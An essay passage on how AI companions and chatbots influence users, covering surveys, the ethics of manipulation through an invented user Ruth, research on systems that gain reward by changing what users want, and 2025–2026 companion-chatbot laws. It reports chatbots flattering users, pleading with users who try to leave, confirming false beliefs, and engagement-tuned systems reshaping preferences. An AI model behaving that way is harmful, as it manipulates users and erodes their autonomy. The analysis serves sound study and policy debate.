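Surveys can measure how often people consult chatbots more easily than whether chatbots replace other people. Ryan McBain and colleagues found in 2025 that 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21, had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. About two-thirds of these users did so at least monthly, and more than nine in ten found the advice helpful. In the Common Sense Media survey of teenagers, about a third of companion users had discussed something serious with a chatbot instead of a person, but 80% spent more time with friends than with chatbots.

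The answers about serious matters come closest to showing that one influence has displaced another. But a person who answered "instead of a person" might otherwise have talked to a mother who would have given good advice, or might have told nobody. A better survey would ask people whom they consulted about their last important decision, in what order, and whose advice they took.

Researchers can measure influence by tracking changes in people's language, without asking them to report it. Some of the chatbot vocabulary in YouTube talks may come from scripts. Tom Juzek and colleagues at Florida State University avoided that problem in 2025 by analysing 22 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. Words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common after 2022, while their everyday synonyms showed no such trend. Some of these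 words may already have been spreading, and chatbots may have picked them up early. The podcasters also work in fields where people use chatbots heavily.

Linguists long doubted that television affects how people talk. Children pick up their accents mostly from other children, as Harris would expect. In 2013, however, Jane Stuart-Smith and colleagues reported that some Glasgow teenagers had adopted features of London speech, such as "fink" for "think", and that these were more common among those who were emotionally involved in the London soap opera *EastEnders*. Merely watching television did not show the same association. If attachment to television characters makes people more likely to copy them, attachment to a chatbot, which can reply, might do the same. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who feel close to an AI companion start to talk like it.

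### Differences in kind

On measured size, then, feeds and chatbots do not stand out. The table compares them with older influences in other respects.

| | Parents | Friends | Television | Feeds | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of contact | Many a day in childhood | Often under one a day for adults | Between two and three a day in the US | Several a day for many teenagers | Minutes a day for most users, hours for some |
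| Adapts to the person | Yes | Yes | No | In what it selects | In every reply |
| Reciprocity | Yes, though unequal | Yes | None | Between users | Simulated |
| Interests served | Mostly the child's | Both friends' | Owner's, advertisers' or state's | Platform's, advertisers' and user's | Company's and user's |
| Accountable to | Relatives, schools, courts | Each other | Regulators and a public that sees the same programme | Regulators, but outsiders cannot see each feed | Regulators, but conversations are private |
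| People sharing one source | A few | Dozens | Millions | Millions, who see different posts | Millions, who get different replies |

People still spend more time with the older influences than with chatbots. Participants in the trial by MIT and OpenAI used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, while American teenagers in a 2023 Gallup survey spent an average of 4.8 hours a day on social media. If chatbots turn out to influence people as much as feeds do, they will have done so in far fewer hours of use.

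Reciprocity limits what friends can ask of each other. Someone who wants a friend's company every night has to give something back and will eventually be refused. An AI companion sets no such limit, and the business that runs it has its own interests, usually in selling a subscription or increasing use. Parents also have their own interests, and some put them ahead of their child's. But parents have to live with the result, while a business may never learn how a user's life turned out.

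A chatbot adapts to each user, as parents and friends do, but they reach few people, while a single chatbot can reach millions, as television does. A television programme is the same for every viewer, so anyone can watch it and complain about it, whereas only the user and the company can see what a chatbot said.

Relying on one assistant instead of several friends matters because friends are wrong in different ways, so some of their biases cancel. Suppose each friend pushes a person's opinion in a random direction, with a standard deviation (SD) of 5 points. If the person gives five friends equal weight, their combined push has an SD of 5/√5, or about 2.2 points, compared with 5 for a single adviser. Real friends tend to share biases, so less of the push cancels in practice. But asking the same assistant five times removes none of its built-in bias.

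A company can also change an AI system for all its users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users, noticeably more flattering. It withdrew the update within days, after users complained. Bad habits among parents spread more slowly but are harder to reverse, because no single company controls them.

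## When is it wrong to shape what someone wants?

Parents take their children to church, teachers praise pupils who practise, and friends talk each other into running marathons. They all change what other people want, often without asking permission, which a small child could not give anyway. If this is usually acceptable, changing someone's preferences cannot be wrong in itself, whether a friend or a companion app does it.

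Ruth, an invented user, spends most of her free evenings with friends. After a bad month at work, she starts talking to a companion app. A year later she would rather stay in and talk to it, and she sees her friends about once a month. She is as happy as before and says this life suits her.

Suppose a perfect experiment proved that Ruth would still be going out if she had never installed the app. People could accept these facts and still disagree about whether the app had harmed her. Those who think well-being is only a matter of how people feel would say she has lost nothing, while those who think friendship is part of a good life, whatever it does for someone's mood, would say she has lost a great deal. Others would want to know how the change came about before they judged it. No experiment can decide between these views, because they are about what matters.

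Facts still help show what kind of change it was. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who learn more about what they already value from people whose values change. If Ruth had always found her evenings out dull and the app helped her admit it, she has only come to understand herself better. The case is harder if she used to love those evenings and no longer does.

### Does she want to want it?

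The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. He imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wishes it would not move him to act, while the other is glad to have it. When the unwilling addict gives in, he acts on a desire he does not accept as his own, even though nobody forces him.

By this test, Ruth has a complaint if she wishes she still felt like going out, but not if she approves of her new taste. Frankfurt thought it made no difference how people came to have the desires they endorse.

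That is hard to accept, because whatever produced the desire may also have produced the approval. The social theorist Jon Elster studied such "adaptive preferences" in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) notes that feminist and critical race scholars refuse to take preferences about work, care or risk at face value when people formed them under inequality. Ruth's friends may have stopped inviting her after she turned them down several times. She may now like evenings alone because she rarely has any other kind, and approve of liking them because regret would be painful. The app may also have told her, night after night, that she thrives on her own.

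But adaptation can be healthy. Someone who goes blind and comes to prefer radio to film has not fooled himself, so we can't discredit a preference just because it adapted to circumstances.

A user's approval is weak evidence that an influence was harmless. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these effects. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with this potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

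Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me". But most users who adopted false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, such as conspiracy theories, kept believing them. People may never object to an influence that changed their judgement, though they can regret one that didn't.

Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, so other users may have had regrets later. The high ratings may also reflect a real wish to let someone else decide. The researchers found no confirmed case of a user adopting a value judgement that conflicted with their own values, the kind of change Ruth may have undergone. However, they could have detected one only if the user had recognised it.

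The philosopher John Christman proposed looking at a desire's history and asking whether the person would have resisted it if she had seen how it was forming. Ruth might have been alarmed to learn in January that she would hardly see her friends by December. But whether she would have resisted probably depends on how the app caused this.

### Through her reasons or around them

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. If the app points out that Ruth seemed worn out after her last two Fridays with friends, she can weigh that and disagree. But suppose its developers found that users stay in more often if the companion sounds slightly hurt whenever they mention a friend, and tuned it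 to do so. Ruth would not know about this influence and so could not weigh it. On this definition, the developers would be manipulating her even if the evening in did her good.

Some influences that people call manipulation are open, including nagging, guilt trips and the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when users said goodbye to their companions. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as trickery that leads someone into a faulty belief or a misplaced emotion. Others include pressure that falls short of force. A companion's plea that it needs Ruth could be both trickery and pressure, because it makes her feel guilty about a loneliness that the software probably does not feel and makes leaving unpleasant.

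Good teaching challenges the idea that legitimate influence has to work through reasons. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes a child who has no interest in chess and plays only because an adult offers sweets. In time, the child may come to care about the game itself. The adult could hardly have argued the child into caring about chess, because it is difficult to understand what is good about it before enjoying it.

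The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a course that opens up new careers. It also describes Sarah Buss's argument that people often cultivate romantic love through manipulative behaviour, and that this can be harmless or even valuable. Treating every influence on feelings as wrong would rule out all of this, but allowing appropriate appeals to feelings requires some further way of deciding which appeals are appropriate.

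One relevant difference is what people can do afterwards. The child can now judge chess without the adult's help and no longer needs the sweets. The app's influence on Ruth would resemble good teaching if she had learned to enjoy painting or reading by herself, but it resembles the sweets if she has learned only to want the app.

Software may also lack the intentions that people usually have when they manipulate each other. An algorithm that tries out many messages and keeps those that increase use could end up sending guilt trips that nobody chose. One response is that manipulation requires no intention. Another, from the philosopher Michael Klenk, is that manipulators influence people without caring whether their methods reveal any reasons to them. A company that trained a companion to increase return visits and never checked how it did so would fit this description. *Manipulation and the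 AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intentions to a chatbot based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose or the harm that people could have foreseen, as in negligence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one dimension of manipulation, alongside incentives, covertness and harm.

### Who gains, and can she leave?

The company that sells Ruth her subscription profits when she stays in, while a friend who told her to stay at home and rest would gain nothing. The company's conflict of interest is a reason for suspicion, because it may select whatever methods keep her at home, whether or not they are good for her.

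But people sometimes pay to be changed. Personal trainers and therapists earn more if clients keep coming back, yet many clients want to start enjoying exercise or stop dreading parties. They know what change they are buying and can judge whether they are getting it. Ruth paid for someone to talk to, and her wants changed in a way nobody had mentioned. If she had bought an app that promised to help her enjoy evenings alone after a divorce, the same change would be much easier to defend.

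Good motives don't remove every objection to manipulation either. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution not to return to an abusive partner. He acts for her sake, and many people would think him justified, but an honest way of helping her would still have been better.

Influence is also less worrying if the person can notice it and walk away. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, argues that a robot may be justified in influencing people if it does so openly, helps them towards their own goals and lets them say no with a clear idea of what they are refusing.

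Ruth can delete the app in seconds, but she skipped one evening in ten at first, then one in five, so she never had an obvious moment to notice the change. Leaving has also become harder because her friends have made other plans. She may be attached to the companion too. Kirk and colleagues found that, over a month, people grew sadder about losing a warm chatbot but did not become healthier. Someone who was free to leave on the first day may therefore not be free to leave a year later.

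Some people choose to make an arrangement harder to leave. A gambler may ask a casino to bar him for five years, knowing that he will beg to be let in before then. When he does, the casino restricts him by refusing, but it is following his earlier instructions.

Many other cases are easy. A company would fail every test if it secretly tuned Ruth's companion to sound hurt, had it plead with her when she tried to leave, and profited from her isolation, and if Ruth hated the result. People disagree mainly about cases like the original one, in which Ruth is content.

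### Which Ruth should the app serve?

The gambler's two requests also pose a technical problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Whichever request the assistant follows, it goes against what Alice wanted when she made the other.

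Developers usually represent what a person wants as a single, fixed reward function, R, which scores everything that happens. Carroll and colleagues let it change. Someone in mental state θ scores events with the reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can alter θ. For Ruth, the total over several evenings is:

total = R_θ(evening 1) + R_θ(evening 2) + R_θ(evening 3) + …

Calculating this total requires choosing which θ to use for each evening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sociable Ruth scores an evening out at 6 and an evening in with the app at 2, while solitary Ruth scores them at 3 and 8. For simplicity, suppose also that sociable Ruth permanently becomes solitary Ruth after one evening in. The table compares ten evenings out, which she would choose if the app did not influence her, with ten evenings in.

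| Whose preferences count | Ten evenings out | Ten evenings in | Best action under this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's on each evening | 60 | 74 | Change her |
| Ruth's at the end | 60 | 80 | Change her |
| Ruth's at the start | 60 | 20 | Leave her alone |
| Both Ruths', with a veto for each | 60 (sociable), 30 (solitary) | 20 (sociable), 80 (solitary) | Leave her alone |

If the system scores each evening by what Ruth wants that evening, it accepts a first evening worth 2 in return for nine worth 8. From the fourth evening, the total is higher than it would have been had her preferences stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a change is permanent and the system can satisfy the person better on average afterwards, a system following this rule scores higher by making the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. They argue that recommenders trained for long-term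 engagement roughly follow this rule, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

If only Ruth's final preferences count, one evening is enough to justify changing her, because solitary Ruth rates it 8 in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues compare this to tuning chatbots on human ratings, where raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

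Relying on Ruth's initial preferences can keep her from changing, even though it looks safer. If the developers had measured her preferences when she was already solitary, and she later began to miss her friends, the system would steer her back toward solitude. In a simulation described in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), people did worse overall when AI assistants stuck more closely to their past preferences.

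This rule also fails to prevent unwelcome influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one would not make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would push him to become a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one, even though he would dislike it.

The veto rule allows the system to do only what every version of the person likes at least as much as no intervention. That protects sociable Ruth, but it would also stop the app from coaxing solitary Ruth back to her friends, because she would object.

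Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. One uses the preferences a person would have developed without the system, much like the "safe shifts" proposed for feeds. Under another, the system plans only one step ahead, which can still favour clickbait. The researchers find that each rule either risks harmful influence or is so cautious that the system may be unable to help.

The numbers don't show whether a change is good. If Ruth had spent her evenings out getting drunk, every figure in the table could stay the same, but many people would want the app to change her. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows exactly what the person wants and how each action will change those wants. Since the problem arises even then, better data on users cannot solve it. Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without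 a theory of whose preferences count.

### Asking people what they want to want

One proposal is to let users decide which changes are welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that systems should learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. A recommender that records only clicks cannot distinguish a guilty pleasure, such as a film someone enjoys but wishes they didn't, from an ordinary one. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so he would welcome a change of taste.

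People can also have preferences about *how* they change. Ruth might be happy for a novel to alter her taste for solitude, but not for a sales technique to do it. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) use such preferences to help separate permissible change from manipulation. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people before showing them something likely to change them, much as film classifications warn about violence. It could also show people the preferences it has inferred and let them correct any mistakes.

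Asking Ruth is better than relying on clicks, because developers could learn that she is unhappy with her new habits. But to ask for her consent, they would need to forecast how each item will change her, and no single conversation made her prefer to stay in. Her answers may also vary. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's judgements about who should receive a donated kidney shifted over time. Some shifts may have been real changes of mind and others noise.

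Meta-preferences should not always override the desires they are about, either. A gay man who grew up in a strict church may wish he were not attracted to men. A system that acted on this wish would reinforce his upbringing and work against a desire he may later be glad to have kept.

The biggest difficulty is that a system can change meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin admit this but argue that meta-preferences are more stable. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But an AI companion that talks to someone every night for a year has much more time than a restaurant to change such wishes.

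The numbers for Ruth show that it also matters how a system uses meta-preferences. Suppose sociable Ruth objects to being changed so strongly that she would score the change itself at −50. Counting her preferences on each evening, ten evenings in would now be worth 74 − 50 = 24, well below the 60 for going out, so the system would leave her alone. But each evening in after the first is still worth 2 points more than an evening out. Over n evenings, the totals are:

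evenings in: 2 + 8(n − 1) − 50 = 8n − 56

evenings out: 6n

The total gain equals the penalty after 28 evenings, and from the 29th the system does better by overriding her objection. A small gain that continues for long enough will exceed any fixed penalty.

Kanwal and Tran avoid this by treating meta-preferences as limits that the system may not cross, whatever it would gain. One limit is that a person must not be too dissatisfied when they look back. But Kanwal and Tran measure dissatisfaction by the person's final preferences, so solitary Ruth would approve and the app would pass. Another limit restricts conflict between someone's immediate wants and their deeper values. An app could reduce Ruth's conflict by encouraging her to see her friends or by weakening her belief that friendship matters. Kanwal and Tran do not expect either limit to work alone, and they also want protection against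 manipulation. That requires an independent way to recognise manipulation, which meta-preferences were supposed to help provide.

Meta-preferences may therefore be more useful as a record than as a target for software. If Ruth had written in January that she wanted to see more of her friends, the app could show her this in June, alongside how often she had seen them. She might decide she had changed her mind, or she might phone a friend. The record would not settle whether her January or June preference was right, but it would give her a chance to notice the change while her friends were still inviting her.

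## Can design rules and laws limit dependence?

Lawmakers have begun to regulate how AI companions behave, mostly to protect children, though no law requires an app to show Ruth what she wrote in January. As of early December 2026, some of these rules are in force, others start in 2027, and the European Union's are still only proposed.

| Rule | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | In force since November 2025 | Regular notices that the chatbot is not human, and help for users who mention suicide |
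| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Similar, plus break reminders for minors |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since July 2026 | No inducing emotional dependence, and no virtual partners or relatives for minors |
| New York's second law | Starts 1 January 2027 | No "unsafe" features, of twelve kinds, for minors |
| Laws in nine other states | Start in 2027 | Notices, crisis plans and, in all but one, extra protections for minors |
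| California's SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026, with risk assessments due from July 2027 | Time limits for minors, alerts to parents, and audits |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | No features "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors |

### Notices, reminders and crisis plans

The first American laws deal with two fairly narrow harms. A user may come to think the chatbot is a person, or may mention suicide and get no help. New York's first law requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and direct users to crisis services, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. Companies must also keep reminding users that they are not talking to a human, Pluribus News reports. Neither duty changes how a companion behaves in ordinary conversations. Governor Kathy Hochul had a broader worry,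 telling reporters that young people who turn to AI for friendship may be at risk of "poor social development" and that companies design companions to keep users engaged, according to WSHU (2025).

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers chatbots that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must say that it is not one. When the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report how often they refer users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from ‘unregulated’ AI chatbots*.

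California lawmakers had considered going further. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee summary, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. In July 2025 the bill still addressed "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law has no such clause. Governor Gavin Newsom also vetoed a second bill, AB 1064, which the privacy group EPIC says contained more substantial limits.

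By September 2026, 12 US states had laws on AI companions, but only those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to have a plan for users who mention suicide or self-harm. All but New York's first law and Rhode Island's add protections for minors. These generally limit sexual content, rewards for more use, and emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two Virginia bills on companions and minors failed in 2026 and went to a state commission for study.

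Supporters of stricter rules say that disclosure cannot offset a design that rewards attachment, and the experiments mostly support this view. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, flattery still influenced people who knew they were dealing with an AI. In the study by De Freitas and colleagues, knowing this did not make a chatbot much less comforting.

A reminder every three hours will also reach few people, because most users talk for only minutes a day. Even a teenager who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every night may never see one. Reminders can also backfire, as the Chinese video platform's bedtime campaign did, although a plain notice without celebrities might not.

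### Rules about the relationship itself

New York's second law, which Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is based on the idea that a simulated relationship can itself harm a child. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or has emotions, imply a personal relationship with them, offer personal opinions, flatter them or ask unprompted about their feelings. It may not use health or other personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before. The list also covers sexual content, promoting self-harm, and encouraging secrecy or isolation. The state's attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship and seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

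The legislature passed the bill unanimously. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for it, says technology companies "killed or gutted" similar bills in other states that year. At the signing, Hochul said minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

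Much of the list describes the relationship-seeking behaviour that Kirk and colleagues varied in their UK trial. If teenagers respond as the adults in that trial did, colder chatbots would probably weaken attachment a little. The trial offers less support for the limit on memory, because memory made little difference to most results.

California's SB 1119 relies more on supervision. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). OpenAI supported the bill. Companies must also assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). An earlier summary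 of the bill from the California Legislature has the risk assessments starting on 1 July 2027. The bill also amends the section of SB 243 on break reminders (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026).

Newsom signed related laws at the same time. One puts a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, DanvilleSanRamon reports. Another requires social media companies either to stop offering under-16s features such as infinite scroll and autoplay or to keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Newsom that the law's definition was broad enough to ban social media for that age group, Lecher notes. Alternative feed rankings would leave teenagers on the platforms, but they had only small effects when researchers tested them on adults.

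Article 14 of the EU's proposed KIDS Act would require companies to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it. Companies would have to assess the risks before release, and most would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text.

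China already bans companies from inducing emotional dependence under its Interim Measures, which five state agencies issued on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measures also ban virtual partners and relatives for minors and include rules on copying data, giving notice before a service ends and handling appeals. The ban on inducing dependence seems to cover adults too, so it could protect someone like Ruth, to whom most of the American laws offer little beyond notices and crisis plans.

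### What counts as dependence?

To obey the EU rule, a company would have to predict which features will make children dependent. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises to always be there. No single message is clearly harmful, but weeks of such messages could lead the child to rely on the chatbot more and on people less. But a companion is useful to a lonely teenager because it offers comfort, so lawmakers cannot treat every attachment as a harm. A design that suits a 17-year-old may also be bad for a 10-year-old.

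The UK trial suggests this would be hard to test. A company couldn't identify dependent users by looking for people who liked a chatbot less but wanted it more, because that pattern was nearly as common with cold chatbots as with warm ones. The company could use the pattern to compare two designs, but it would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in the trial. Those people would have to be minors, and some would spend a month using the design the company suspected of causing harm.

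Large companies could afford such trials, but many companion apps come from small ones. The EU proposal exempts micro and small enterprises from monitoring after release, which is when dependence would appear. Roeingh notes that the proposal also does not expressly cover how companies train their models. Much of the apps' warmth and flattery may come from that training.

The *Parents Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), proposed in January for the California ballot, would have raised the same difficulty by prohibiting manipulative design that would "create emotional dependence" in minors. New York's law lists behaviours instead of defining dependence. An inspector can quickly check whether a chatbot claims to have feelings. Other items are vaguer because the law does not say what counts as flattery or a personal opinion. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated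 Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

Rules could define pressure to stay more easily than flattery. When De Freitas and colleagues audited how six companion apps reply to users saying goodbye, one app gave no manipulative replies, so companies can evidently avoid them. A regulator could repeat that audit on each new version of an app. This would detect a companion that begs users not to leave, but not one that users come to depend on because it is pleasant company every night.

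Courts may also address particular harms without defining dependence. ABC News reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

### Whom the definitions catch

New York's second law covers any generative AI that converses with people and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika. A research or technical assistant is exempt only if it cannot talk about anything else. Read literally, the law would stop a general assistant from playing Juliet for a 16-year-old who is rehearsing Romeo, because it would be presenting itself as a human character. If the same teenager mentioned suicide one evening, the assistant could not use that information the next, because the law's clause on memory has no exception for safety. The EU proposal allows for this case.

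The law also affects adults, because a company may offer the listed features only after checking that a user is not a minor, and it cannot rely on the user's word. Adults who decline to prove their age will get the restricted chatbot. Companies must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous.

Restrictions on companion chatbots may take comfort away from some young people. Critics such as Ambrose, who thinks lawmakers overreact to each new technology, would rather give parents better controls. New York's rules would make chatbots for minors less like the caring companion that De Freitas and colleagues tested and more like their formal assistant, which relieved loneliness much less. But those results were immediate effects in adults, and the UK trial detected no lasting benefit from extra warmth. This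 evidence suggests that the typical teenager would lose some short-term relief but little lasting benefit, though the relief could matter a great deal to a few isolated teenagers.

### What companies have changed

Character.AI first limited under-18s to two hours of conversation a day. In October 2025, under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for them by late November (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Disrupted Companionship*). Meta has also restricted what minors can do with its chatbots. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025 and now routes some conversations about emotional distress to models that reason before they answer.

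There is little evidence on whether these changes make users less dependent. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that an update had led to about 80% fewer replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance. That figure covers only what the chatbot wrote, so users may have become just as attached to it. Teenagers who lose access to one app can also move to another with fewer safeguards, and the first company's data would not show the move.

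The best reason to expect less sycophantic models to help is the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a neutral chatbot left people more satisfied with their real social contact than an affirming one did. But most people preferred the affirming chatbot when given a choice, so a company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose customers unless the law requires rivals to do the same.

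### When a companion changes or disappears

Safeguards can hurt people who are already attached to an AI companion. Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company shut down, restricted or altered a companion. Half of the cases were partly or wholly due to safety, the law or another company's rules. The rest had commercial or technical causes, such as a maker of children's robots running out of money.

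For 19 of these cases, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments in Reddit forums about the products, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Software estimated the daily share of posts that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. To allow for wider trends, the researchers also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. In simplified form, their model was:

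expected level = earlier level and trend + wider trends + jump at the change + new trend afterwards

On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety jumped by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. The last figure is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before the change (a hypothetical figure), an 11.5% jump in the odds would mean about one more such post in every 900.

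When a change removed or severely restricted something the relationship depended on, such as a particular character or romantic conversation, the odds of suicidal expression rose about 46% more than after milder changes. Loneliness rose about 49% more when the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations, though the plausible range is 7% to 108%. Advance notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction. But Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss if they knew beforehand that a chatbot would end the interaction.

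The share of distressed posts could have grown even if no more people were in distress, because upset users may have posted more than usual and contented users less. The researchers also left out most changes that nobody had complained about, which probably exaggerates the average reaction. The language of grief became more positive after the changes that did most to cut off relationships, which is hard to explain and may mean that the software did not measure grief well.

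The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The service still worked, but users protested that they had lost a friend or companion. OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Do and colleagues distinguish this removal from the April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o more flattering but left it available. A replacement can feel like a stranger to someone attached to the old model, even if it is safer or more capable.

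As China introduced the new rules, several large companies restricted or withdrew characters that users had created, while others adjusted theirs and kept them running. Yuan and colleagues studied 89 discussions of this on the social network RedNote, with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. Some users moved their companions to other apps by copying conversations and character descriptions. Others tried to rebuild them on their own computers, which took equipment and skills that many people lacked. A few felt their companion had come back. Others found that the copy could repeat facts about their past but no longer seemed like the same companion, and one compared this to losing a lover a second time.

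Users disagreed about whom to blame. The measures did not prescribe how companies should withdraw companions, and companies handled it differently. One user reported that the chatbot Doubao offered no way to export conversations, while another said that Qianwen did. Some suspected ByteDance, which owns Doubao, of using the rules as an excuse to move people to Maoxiang, its companion app. The study cannot show whether they were right or how common any reaction was. People who post about losing a companion are probably more attached than most, and 31 of the 120 sampled posts were gone before the researchers could collect the discussions.

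Many of the users did not oppose regulation as such. Some said they would have accepted age checks or reasonable charges if they could have kept their companions. Others asked for longer notice, complete exports or permission to keep reading their old conversations. Some argued that people often turn to AI because they have no other support, so taking it away can leave them with even less.

Distress at losing a companion is part of what emotional dependence means, so supporters of these rules can cite it as a sign that the rules were needed, and critics can cite it as a harm that the rules caused. Both may be right. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by applying strict limits to new users first and giving existing users several months' notice. New York's law does neither, and companies have about nine weeks between the signing and 1 January to change the companions that minors already have.
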